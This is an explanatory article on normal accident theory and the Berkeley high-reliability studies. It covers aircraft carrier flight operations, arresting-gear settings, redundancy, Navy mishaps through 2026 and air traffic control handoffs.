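# Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids as evidence against normal accident theory

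## What does normal accident theory claim, and what did the Berkeley group set out to study?

Normal accident theory explains why certain hazardous technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999). He traced these accidents to the way a system's parts connect, and concluded that training, equipment and safeguards can make them rarer but never rule them out. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying three operations that looked like exceptions: flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, and the electricity system of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Their work led to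 high reliability theory, whose central claim is that suitable organization, training and culture can keep serious accidents very rare even in hazardous, complex systems.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's argument starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he lists design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as sources of failure. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. These safeguards can usually handle a single failure, but they can fail when two or more failures, each perhaps trivial, interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no training manual covers.

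Perrow calls the property that makes this possible interactive complexity. The parts of an interactively complex system can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see or understand. For example, a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has a connection outside the main production sequence, and a fault can travel along it. Perrow's other sources of complexity are parts that happen to sit close together, single components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a stoppage halfway along holds up the later stations and everyone can see why.

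Perrow distinguishes complexity from sophistication. He notes that building fighter planes is difficult but linear, while a university is complex. He also warns that planned, visible interactions make up most of what happens in a system of any size, so complexity is a matter of degree.

Complexity makes it hard for operators to understand what is happening. After an unplanned interaction, they act on a wrong picture of the system, often for a critical period. They tend to interpret the signals as a problem they already know, and to blame a faulty instrument for readings that do not fit. This is often sensible, since instruments do fail.

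In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack or time to stop it. The process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method produces the result. Staff of a loosely coupled organization can improvise a substitute or postpone a step, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on buffers and backups that designers planned in advance, which an unforeseen interaction is likely to get past.

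An organization can cope with either complexity or tight coupling alone. If a system is complex but loosely coupled, people have time to work out what went wrong. If it is tightly coupled but linear, they can recognize the failure and follow a rehearsed response. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, the failure spreads faster than anyone can understand it. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or "normal accident", in which several small failures interact unexpectedly and bring down the system.

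Perrow thought that adding safeguards was partly self-defeating, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Dulac, Marais and Leveson, who come from engineering, accept Perrow's point about redundancy (having more than one person, unit or device able to do or check a task). But they object that he treats it as the only way to make a system safer, when designers can also remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Perrow himself recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear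 and more loosely coupled. He thought accidents were inevitable only in systems that stay complex and tightly coupled.

### An organization that has to be two things at once

The Berkeley studies bear most directly on Perrow's further argument that tight coupling and interactive complexity call for opposite kinds of control. Tight coupling calls for centralized control, because events move fast, the response has to be immediate and uniform, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. But when a system is interactively complex, the operators closest to the equipment are the ones who can make sense of a strange combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to depart from the standard response.

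A system with both properties therefore needs an organization that is centralized and decentralized at the same time, which Perrow considered difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that risky systems tended to err towards centralization because designers and managers prefer it. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would reduce efficiency. If some organization could switch between the two modes or combine them, this step of the argument would be in doubt even if the rest were correct.

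### Three Mile Island

According to Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the accident of March 1979 probably began when a faulty check valve let water into the equipment that purifies the plant's feedwater. Staff had closed two other valves for a routine test and had not reopened them. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. The control room indicator showed this valve as closed because it registered the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position.

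Emergency pumps began injecting water at high pressure. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the core. They could see that pressure was low in the core but rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the cooling circuit, and these readings seemed to contradict each other. They feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency water. More than half of the core melted. Perrow's encyclopedia entry credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that stopped it from going further. Perrow counted four failures that had combined. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four alone.

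Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, instead blamed the failure of one valve and the operators' failure to follow correct procedure afterwards. The President's Commission on the accident spread the blame more widely but also laid most of it on the operators. Perrow's best evidence against both accounts is an earlier event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In September 1977 the same type of valve failed there and the operators also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and they found the fault before any damage occurred. Engineers at Babcock and Wilcox then wrote a memo warning against cutting back the water. The memo was held up for months, partly because other experts in the company thought that keeping the water on would be dangerous. After Three Mile Island the company sent out an instruction to keep it on, but this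 proved dangerous at another plant, and the experts moved back towards the old instruction.

All this makes it hard to say that the operators should have known better, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have prevented the accident. Besides the Davis-Besse memo, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described much of the sequence in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1977. Perrow answers that the commission was receiving some 2,000 event reports a year, and that the ones that mattered can be picked out only in hindsight. An organization much better at noticing and circulating such warnings might have acted on these, and whether such organizations can exist is a central question in the later dispute.

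### What "normal" means

Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal." Perrow meant that the possibility of such accidents is built into the system, and he said explicitly that the word did not refer to how often they happen. He pointed out that death is also normal, though each person dies only once. Such accidents are rare because everything has to combine in just the wrong way. He was less careful about rates in his 1981 article, where he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and told readers to expect about sixteen more within five years, but the definition in his book includes no such number.

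Component failure accidents, such as a dam giving way, are far more common. In these accidents, one part, procedure or person fails, and people can understand how the consequences follow. They can kill thousands. Perrow thought they were preventable in principle but often not prevented, because of pressure to produce and investigations that stop at blaming the operator.

Perrow did not count the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, the gas release at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as true system accidents, since in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. His critics and followers have applied the term more loosely. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), the Berkeley group's early report on carriers, lists Bhopal and Chernobyl with Three Mile Island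 as examples that meet Perrow's criteria. A complex and tightly coupled system can also have an ordinary component failure. But if most of the famous disasters fall outside the theory, then it covers fewer accidents than its reputation suggests, and an organization can avoid disaster for decades mainly by preventing ordinary failures.

### The chart of industries

Perrow arranged some two dozen industries and institutions on a chart with two axes. One runs from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. A selection of his placements looks like this:

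| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, government agencies with several goals |

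System accidents belong to the upper right of Perrow's chart. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but a dean can reverse a mistaken decision and a department can replace an absent teacher. Perrow proposed redesigning, sharply scaling back or abandoning the systems in the upper right that could kill hundreds of people at once. Systems can also move on the chart, and he thought that most had started out complex and tightly coupled and had become less so with experience. The chart includes airways and power grids but not aircraft carriers, and the correct position of the three Berkeley cases is disputed.

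The placements are Perrow's own judgments. He concedes in a footnote, quoted at length in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), that he may have inferred complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents. For example, he may have reasoned that air traffic control has few system accidents, so it "must" not be very complex or tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. A chart made this way could never turn out wrong. Leveson and colleagues add that the chart treats every plant in an industry as having the same structure, although engineers build nuclear plants to quite different designs. They would instead classify each system by looking directly at how its parts connect.

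### The Berkeley project

Three people began the Berkeley research: Todd La Porte, a political scientist; Gene Rochlin, who taught in the university's energy and resources program; and Karlene Roberts, an organizational psychologist in the business school. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. As Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, the group started with organizations that had ample opportunity to fail and had not. Most research on accidents starts with accidents that have already happened.

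According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, the Berkeley researchers decided at the outset that certain organizations qualified as reliable, and never meant to draw a large sample and test which members of it were. This choice limits what the studies can prove about causes. The first three cases were the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electric operations and power generation departments of Pacific Gas and Electric, and the peacetime flight operations of a Navy carrier group with two nuclear-powered carriers, USS Enterprise and USS Carl Vinson. The utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon was added later. Roberts recalls Diablo Canyon as one of the original three, but the 1987 article refers to the utility's grid management.

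The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson. People from the other two organizations also attended, and managers from all three found that they faced much the same problems. The researchers soon gave up on questionnaires and formal interviews, which are useful only to someone who already knows what to ask. Instead, they watched people at work and talked with them individually and in groups. They followed the two carriers, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, USS Theodore Roosevelt.

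The group wanted to know how such organizations come into being, how they coordinate work and make decisions in routine and abnormal conditions, what their members expect of one another, and how new technology affects them. It did not plan to offer advice. Rochlin later wrote, "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there."

The Berkeley researchers saw hundreds of ordinary working hours, whereas Perrow built his theory largely from documents written after accidents, which contain little about the days when nothing happened. But the researchers were guests, and Perrow suspected them of having grown too close to the people they studied. The 1987 article, which appeared in a Navy journal, does thank the Navy as a "gracious host". Roberts has pointed out that the group also knew little of the organizations' past and studied only parts of them. Flight operations are one of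 many things that happen on a carrier, and the carrier is one part of the Navy.

La Porte and Paula Consolini summarized the puzzle in the title of a 1991 paper, "Working in Practice but Not in Theory". Existing theories of organization mostly described bodies that can tolerate failure and learn by trial and error. The organizations in the Berkeley study could not learn that way, because the first serious error might leave no chance for another trial. They also had to keep up a high level of service while staying safe, so they could not slow down whenever conditions became difficult. By textbook standards, a carrier's flight operations looked confused and inefficient. A chief petty officer on a flight deck said "On paper, it can't, and it don't" when the researchers asked him how the system works.

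The Berkeley group presented all this as a set of observations that existing theory did not explain, and did not claim to have disproved Perrow. The idea that the two theories are rivals owes more to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose 1993 book on accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons cast the Berkeley work as the optimistic theory and Perrow's as the pessimistic one. La Porte objected the next year that the two did not compete. He said his group's research followed on from Perrow's, but Perrow rejected that connection.

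### What would count as a counterexample

Whatever the Berkeley group intended, its evidence can count against normal accident theory only if the systems it studied are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Perrow would expect a system that lacks either property to be safe, and Dulac and colleagues raise this objection to the Berkeley cases. Because of the circularity that Perrow conceded, an analyst has to establish both properties from how the system works, not from its accident record.

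A system used to test the theory must also be capable of catastrophic failure. A clean record can be misleading, because a catastrophe requires other conditions besides an accident. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal. None became a Bhopal, because the other conditions were missing, such as wind in the wrong direction or a population living close by without warning. A fair test therefore has to count accidents and near misses that didn't become disasters.

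Finally, the system must have run long enough that one would expect a failure by now. This condition is hard to apply because the theory doesn't say how often accidents should happen. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no past record without a normal accident rules out a future one. Taken strictly, that would make the theory impossible to refute. A workable version of the condition is that the system has had so many chances to fail that its record would be surprising if Perrow were right about systems of its kind. Roberts suggested in 1990 counting the times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count reached tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that one can imagine a possible disaster in every second of hazardous work, so almost any organization still in business would pass. They would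 instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation.

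## How do aircraft carriers launch and land aircraft with so few accidents?

Carrier crews have many chances to fail, because a typical deployment of six to eight months includes eight to ten thousand arrested landings, or traps, according to Rochlin and colleagues. In each one, a hook under the aircraft catches a steel cable stretched across the deck, and machinery attached to the cable has to stop the aircraft before it runs into the sea. The Berkeley researchers thought carriers worked closer to their limits than either of the other two operations they studied. A senior officer told them to picture San Francisco airport with one short, rocking runway, aircraft landing and taking off at the same time, live bombs lying around and a workforce of 20-year-olds.

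### One launch and recovery cycle

Flight operations usually run in cycles of an hour to an hour and a half. In each cycle, the crew launches one group of aircraft and then lands the group launched in the previous cycle. A delay in launching therefore keeps the earlier group in the air, burning fuel.

The first job is parking the aircraft, which sailors call spotting. The aircraft handling officer plans it in Flight Deck Control, a room in the ship's tower, by moving miniature aircraft around a model of the deck. This is difficult. One of the Berkeley researchers tried it and jammed the model so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

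Before a launch, directors use hand signals to guide the aircraft to a catapult. A sailor holds up a board showing the aircraft's weight and the pilot confirms it, because the crew has to match the catapult's force to it. Other sailors attach the aircraft to the catapult, check it for leaks and loose panels, and arm its weapons. The pilot runs the engines up to full power, moves the controls through their full range and salutes. The catapult officer makes a last check and gives the signal to launch, and the aircraft reaches flying speed in two or three seconds.

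Returning aircraft wait near the ship and come in one at a time. Lights beside the landing area show each pilot whether the approach is too high or too low. Landing signal officers, who are pilots themselves, watch from a platform close to where the aircraft touch down. Until almost the last moment, they can order a pilot to go round again. As the wheels hit the deck, the pilot pushes the engines to full power in case the hook misses every cable and the aircraft has to take off again. If the hook catches, the aircraft stops, the deck crew frees the cable, and directors hurry the aircraft out of the way because the next one may be only a minute behind.

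### Setting the arresting gear

The carriers in the Berkeley study had four cables, each with its own arresting engine, a hydraulic machine below deck that resists as the cable runs out. Operators have to adjust the resistance for every aircraft. The gear absorbs the aircraft's kinetic energy by pulling with a force F over a distance d, so Fd = ½mv² for an aircraft of mass m landing at speed v. According to Báo Mới's *Vì sao máy bay EA-18G Growler gặp sự cố hãm đà*, a Vietnamese news article about a recent accident, the gear on USS Dwight D. Eisenhower can stop about 24.5 tonnes moving at 241 km/h in roughly 96 metres. If the operators set the force for an aircraft a fifth lighter, and the force stayed constant throughout the stop, the stopping distance would grow by a quarter, to 120 metres.

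If the arresting gear is set much too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. If it is set much too heavy, it can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and the aircraft then usually goes into the sea too. Smaller errors may damage only the cable or the airframe.

Several people help set the arresting gear's engines for the weight of each aircraft. On the final approach, the pilot reports the aircraft's type and remaining fuel by radio. Staff in the tower, called primary flight control, identify the aircraft and pass the correct setting to the engine compartments, where a separate team sets each engine by hand. The tower and the landing signal officers' platform both repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. If the gear is not ready, the landing signal officers send the aircraft around for another approach. On a day of heavy flying, the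 teams make between 600 and 1,000 settings.

While the researchers were aboard USS Enterprise in April 1987, the ship took its 250,000th arrested landing. Crews set four arresting-gear engines for each landing, so they had made about a million settings, and no wrong setting was recorded as having caused the loss of an aircraft. On the newer USS Carl Vinson, nobody could remember a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings.

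Serious errors had happened elsewhere, though. Experienced officers and chief petty officers told Rochlin and colleagues of perhaps six or seven in the whole US fleet over twenty years. From this the researchers estimated that a wrong setting goes uncorrected and has serious consequences about once in a million settings, a rate they compared to the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. They do not show the calculation. As a rough check, thirteen carriers with 10,000 landings a year each would produce 2.6 million landings and 10.4 million settings in twenty years. Six or seven errors would then be one in about 1.6 million settings, or one in about 400,000 landings.

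The estimate depends entirely on the veterans' memories, but it is about the right size if they remembered correctly. It also leaves out mistakes that caused no harm, such as a wrong setting on any of the three engines whose cables the hook didn't catch. The Navy kept no record of setting errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody knows how many the checks caught. The teams may have hardly ever made a mistake, in which case the checks mattered little, or they may have made one every day and avoided accidents almost entirely because of the checks.

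Aircraft pass very close to one another when crews move them around the deck. The Berkeley group also reported that two aircraft touched about once in 7,000 moves, or about once every twelve days at 600 moves a day. A scraped wingtip is much less dangerous than a failed landing, but Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Sees Steady Increase In Aviation Mishaps* reports that most aircraft incidents on board ship come from moving aircraft and equipment around, not from flying.

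### Stopping, listening and paying heed

A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck can suspend flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so if something is badly wrong. A superior may later review or even criticize the decision, but Rochlin and colleagues found that nobody penalizes a sailor for being wrong, and that a sailor who was right is often congratulated publicly.

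The rule exists because events on the deck move too fast for sailors to check with their superiors first. Senior officers still decide what the ship will do that day, but whoever sees a danger first can stop operations. This partly answers Perrow's argument that an organization can hardly be centralized and decentralized at once, and air traffic controllers shift authority in a different way. Stopping usually causes little disruption on a carrier, since aircraft in the air can wait or refuel from a tanker aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues do not report how often sailors used this power, or how often they were right to, so it is hard to judge how many accidents it prevented.

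Almost everyone involved in a landing also talks constantly over several channels at once, saying what they are doing and confirming what others have done. The researchers could make little sense of this at first, but they came to realize that experienced sailors were listening mainly for departures from the routine they expected. The sailors immediately noticed a wrong number or a missing reply. This only works if the listeners know one another's jobs well enough to know what they should hear.

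Karl Weick and Karlene Roberts built a theory on these observations in their 1993 article "Collective Mind in Organizations". They wanted to explain how a crew can act intelligently as a group when none of its members understands the whole operation. They proposed that crews do this through "heedful interrelating", in which each person keeps in mind how their task fits with everyone else's and adjusts it to what the joint work needs. For example, a director acts heedfully if he hands an aircraft over to the next director and watches until that director has taken charge of it. If he turns away a second earlier, he has still done his own job, but has left a gap between his work and the next director's. Weick and Roberts expected such gaps to cause accidents even when every individual is skilled.

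The idea explains why a crew of competent people can still perform badly together. But the article relies on field observation and does not measure heed separately from performance. Without such a measure, a researcher could call a crew heedful just because it has had no accidents, which is much like the circularity Perrow conceded in his own chart.

### Training a crew that keeps changing

Almost the entire crew of a carrier changes every forty months or so, and half the officers leave each year. Replacements arrive even in the middle of a deployment. Many of the new officers have never done their particular job before, because the Navy trains its officers as generalists.

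The Navy's manuals do not fully explain how to run a carrier. Rochlin and colleagues describe them as a record of past errors, useful for ruling out actions that have gone wrong before. They explain single tasks in detail but contain little about how the tasks fit together, and probably no one in the Navy is familiar with all the manuals. When the Navy tried to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson, the system needed nearly complete information about how the ship worked, which proved close to impossible to collect.

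Crews retain their skills by teaching one another. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, often have many years in one trade and move between similar ships. Many officers have served on other carriers. Newcomers arrive a few at a time, so someone experienced is nearly always there to show them what to do. A lieutenant commander may be learning his job, training his juniors and preparing for his next post at the same time. Before each deployment, the crew also trains for many weeks with single aircraft, then for many more with an increasingly crowded deck.

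The Berkeley researchers even credited the turnover with making carriers more reliable. Young officers question established routines and old chiefs defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining procedures that a settled workforce might carry out without thinking. The procedures have to be robust enough for beginners to follow. People who transfer also carry useful ideas from ship to ship, often as sea stories.

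It is plausible that turnover makes carriers safer, but the researchers had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison. Their other two cases, air traffic control and the electric utility, count against the idea, because both depended on long experience and stable teams and the researchers considered them highly reliable too. The researchers also acknowledge that, because of turnover, officers may never again perform a task they have become good at, and the ship often loses improvements before they become habit. The evidence better supports the view that the Navy has learned to cope with turnover than the view that turnover makes it safer.

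### Several kinds of redundancy

The most familiar kind of redundancy on a carrier is technical. The ship has spare radar antennas, computers and other essential equipment. It also carries as many aircraft and spare parts as it can, so that it can keep fighting after breakdowns and losses. Rochlin and colleagues call this supply redundancy. It makes accidents more likely because a full deck is harder to work on. The researchers thought that carrying fewer aircraft and parts would make moving aircraft around considerably less dangerous.

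They were most interested in decision redundancy, which has two parts. One is cross-checking, as with the arresting gear. The other is having someone ready to take over when a unit fails, which is difficult on a ship with no room for spare departments. The Navy partly solves this by running units below capacity so that they can absorb extra work, but mostly by training people to do jobs other than their own. For example, no other room on the ship could replace the Combat Direction Center, a vulnerable room where fairly junior officers direct the ship's fighting, but each of its tasks has a backup on the carrier or elsewhere in the battle group. If the center stopped working, a radar aircraft or another ship could direct the fighters.

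How well a set of checks prevents accidents depends on whether the checks can fail together. Suppose the arresting-gear setting goes through four checks before each landing, and each check misses one error in 100. If the checks are independent, the probability that all four miss the same error is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Even if the setting were initially wrong for every landing, a ship making 10,000 landings per deployment would land an aircraft with the wrong setting only about once in 10,000 deployments.

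Now suppose that the tower misidentifies the aircraft once in 1,000 landings, and that all four checks compare the setting with this wrong identification. Each check passes, because the setting matches what everyone has heard. The ship would then make ten landings per deployment with the wrong setting, which is 100,000 times the rate for independent checks. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. A check based on other information would help, such as a landing signal officer who can see that the approaching aircraft is not the type the tower announced. A fifth check against the tower's identification would make no difference.

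The Navy's arrangement guards against shared errors to some extent. Because separate teams set the engines in separate compartments, Rochlin and colleagues reasoned that all four settings could be wrong together only if the mistake came from the tower, where there were further independent checks. If the veterans' recollections are even roughly right, shared errors got through far less often than once in 1,000 landings. But one serious error in 400,000 landings is still 250 times the worked example's rate of one in 100 million, even though that example assumed an error at the start of every landing.

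In a 2004 article about guarding nuclear facilities, "The Problem of Redundancy Problem," Scott Sagan later described how redundancy can make a system less safe. An added safeguard can itself cause a failure that brings down the others. For example, each extra guard is another person who might be working for the thieves. People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers who feel well protected may take larger risks, leaving the organization no safer than before.

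Shirking could easily happen when a dozen people are listening on a channel and each assumes that another will speak up. It is probably less of a problem on a carrier than among guards at a site where nothing happens for years, since landings come every minute or so and sailors on deck could be hurt if one goes wrong. The temptation to take larger risks is harder to dismiss. A carrier exists to put aircraft in the air, and any spare safety margin can be used to fly more of them or prepare them faster. Something like this had already happened on USS Forrestal.

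### The disasters of 1967, 1969 and 1981

On 29 July 1967, off the coast of Vietnam, an electrical surge fired a rocket from a fighter parked on the Forrestal's deck. The rocket hit another aircraft and ruptured its fuel tank. Burning fuel spread under aircraft loaded with bombs, the bombs began to explode within about two minutes, and 134 men died.

Two safeguards should have kept the rocket from firing. One was a safety pin in the launcher, and the other was a rule that crews should connect the rockets to the aircraft's electrical system only once the aircraft was on the catapult. To save time, the crew had started connecting them earlier and relying on the pin, but that day the pin was not in place. This is the danger Sagan described, since having the pin made it seem acceptable to drop the rule. The Forrestal fire also comes close to what Perrow meant by a system accident, because a missing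 pin, a shortcut and a power surge, each minor, combined to set the ship on fire.

In January 1969, near Hawaii, exhaust from a machine used to start aircraft engines overheated a rocket on the deck of USS Enterprise. The rocket exploded, and the fire and further explosions killed 28 people. In May 1981, off Florida, an EA-6B Prowler crashed on the deck of USS Nimitz while landing at night, and the crash and fire killed 14.

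All three accidents happened roughly within the twenty years over which the veterans recalled six or seven serious setting errors. Crews on the Enterprise, where 28 people died, had made a million settings without losing an aircraft to a wrong one. The estimate covers only one well-defined task, and the disasters came from other parts of the work. The Berkeley group began visiting carriers only a few years after the Nimitz crash, so its description of them as highly reliable must mean reliable for such a hazardous activity.

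After the fires, the Navy improved its firefighting training and deck sprinklers and made its bombs more resistant to heat. No flight-deck accident on an American carrier since the 1981 Nimitz crash has killed as many people. Naval aircraft losses overall had been falling since the 1950s.

### Mishap rates up to 2026

The Navy's most serious accident category is the Class A mishap, which AVweb's *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* defines as an accident that causes a death or a permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or does at least $2.5 million of damage. The rates below and the figures for earlier years come from Naval Safety Command (2026), the Navy's safety office. The counts for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, come from AVweb.

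| Class A aviation mishaps, US Navy | Yearly average, fiscal 2016–25 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, in flight | 8.2 | 11 | 11 |
| Crewed aircraft, other | 2.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Uncrewed aircraft | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **10.7** | **12** | **16** |
| Total per 100,000 flight hours | 1.31 | 1.60 | 2.12 (to 25 August) |

The total for 2026 was the highest since 2014, but the increase over 2025 came from ground accidents and uncrewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft had 11 flight mishaps in each year, somewhat above the average. If mishaps happened at random at the ten-year average rate, a year with 16 or more would occur about once every thirteen years. The 2026 total is therefore concerning, but it does not prove that naval aviation has become more dangerous.

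These figures also cover all Navy flying, much of which happens far from any ship. Naval Safety Command's *Mishap Stats FY25* (2025) lists the 12 mishaps in fiscal 2025, eight of which happened at or near US locations, including two hard helicopter landings in Milton, Florida. The same document gives a total rate of 1.94, but this looks like a mistake. Its flight mishap rate implies about 750,000 flight hours, which would make the total rate 1.60, as printed in the later edition.

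The accident count excludes some carrier losses. When a fighter rolled off USS Harry S. Truman in April 2025, the Navy classed it as a combat loss because the ship was turning to avoid a missile, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*.

### The Harry S. Truman deployment

The Truman lost three F/A-18 Super Hornets and collided with a merchant ship during a single deployment between September 2024 and May 2025, much of it spent in combat in the Red Sea. All the crew members survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the Navy's findings on each event. These findings are useful evidence about the Berkeley group's explanation because in several cases the investigators found that the practices described in 1987 had been missing or had broken down.

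In December 2024, the escorting cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Truman's own jets and nearly hit another. Investigators blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, weak cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake, so the redundancy that comes from people checking each other had failed. Investigators found that the February 2025 collision was avoidable and that the carrier's bridge team had failed to steer safely past the merchant ship.

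The April loss began in the hangar, below the flight deck. According to The Washington Times (2025), sailors had removed the chocks and chains holding a jet to close the hangar doors. The ship then turned to evade a missile, the jet's brakes failed, and it rolled overboard with the tractor attached to it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command says everyone had followed standard procedure. The main cause was the brake failure, but the bridge, flight deck control and hangar control had also communicated poorly. Several ordinary things combined, as in Perrow's system accidents, but anyone who had known that the jet was loose and that the ship was about to turn would have seen the danger. The investigators thought proper communication could have prevented the loss, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

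The arresting gear failed on 6 May 2025. A Super Hornet caught the fourth cable in what looked like a normal landing, but the cable gave way and the jet went off the deck too slowly to fly. U.S. Fleet Forces Command traced the failure to a malfunctioning sheave damper, a hydraulic shock absorber in the arresting gear. The Washington Examiner reports that the root cause was the crew's failure to install the proper clevis washer. The investigators also cited poor maintenance, too few staff, gaps in knowledge and training, and the strain of constant combat operations.

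The conversation that checks the weight settings could not have caught this fault, because a dozen people can agree that all four engines have the correct setting while one engine has a part missing. The Berkeley group's estimate of one serious error in a million covers only wrong settings, not other failures of the arresting gear. Maintenance has its own inspections, but they do not take place with many people listening, and a mistake may stay hidden for many landings.

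On 28 September 2026, the Eisenhower's arresting gear failed as an EA-18G Growler was landing off Virginia, and the two aviators ejected, according to WTKR's *Navy*, a local television report. The accident injured eight people in all, according to *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap* (Ceder, 2026). The Navy did not immediately give a cause, and sent the ship back to port so experts could inspect its launch and landing equipment before flights resumed. A cable on the same ship broke in March 2016 and injured eight sailors, but the aircraft managed to fly away.

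The pace of operations is a likely reason for some of the recent accidents. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that a ship working so hard for so long has more opportunities for accidents and wears out its people and equipment, including the non-slip coating on the deck. WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026) reports a similar warning from Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, although the safety command has not named a root cause. Rochlin and colleagues saw the same risk in 1987, when they called the Navy a "can-do" organization that was reluctant to admit it was not ready until the situation was serious. A sailor on the flight deck can halt the next landing but cannot change the length of the deployment or the number of people assigned to maintenance.

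## How do air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart?

Sailors on a flight deck can see one another, but air traffic controllers have to coordinate with people in other buildings, sometimes hundreds of miles away, and with pilots they only hear over the radio. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the American system, places controllers in three kinds of facility. Tower controllers handle aircraft on the runways and within a few miles of the airport. Approach controllers guide aircraft climbing away from or descending towards an airport, and controllers at about twenty large centers handle the long stretch of flight in between.

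### Sectors, spacing and handoffs

Each center divides its airspace into sectors, blocks of sky with fixed boundaries. One controller watches each sector on radar and talks to the pilots in it. When a sector is busy, a second controller plans ahead and telephones the neighboring sectors. At cruising height, controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (2,000 feet at the highest levels when the Berkeley group did its research). Closer to an airport, three miles is usually enough, but controllers leave extra room behind a heavy aircraft because its wake can roll a smaller one.

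If two aircraft come closer than the minimum, controllers call it a loss of separation. Most of these events do no harm, because the minimum includes a margin for correcting mistakes. The margin lasts longer when aircraft converge slowly. Two jets flying straight at each other at 480 knots each close a five-mile gap in about 19 seconds, but a jet following another and flying 20 knots faster takes 15 minutes. Much of a controller's skill lies in arranging traffic early so that aircraft converge slowly or not at all.

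An aircraft passing from one sector to the next could easily end up with neither controller watching it, so controllers follow a fixed sequence called a handoff. The first controller sends an electronic request, which makes the aircraft's label flash on the next controller's display. The next controller checks that there is room and accepts. If there is no room, the next controller refuses, and the first has to slow, turn or hold the aircraft. The first controller tells the pilot to change radio frequency only after the next controller has accepted. The pilot reads the new frequency back and then calls the next controller, who is expecting the call and will notice if it does not come.

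Refusing aircraft works only if controllers do it rarely, because the sector behind soon fills up too. Staff at a national command center therefore try to keep too many aircraft from arriving in one place. If thunderstorms reduce landings at Chicago, the staff hold flights to Chicago on the ground at other airports. They can also require control facilities to send aircraft onward at set intervals. The FAA relied heavily on such measures after the government dismissed striking controllers in 1981. Some analysts argue that sectors and spacing make the whole system loosely coupled.

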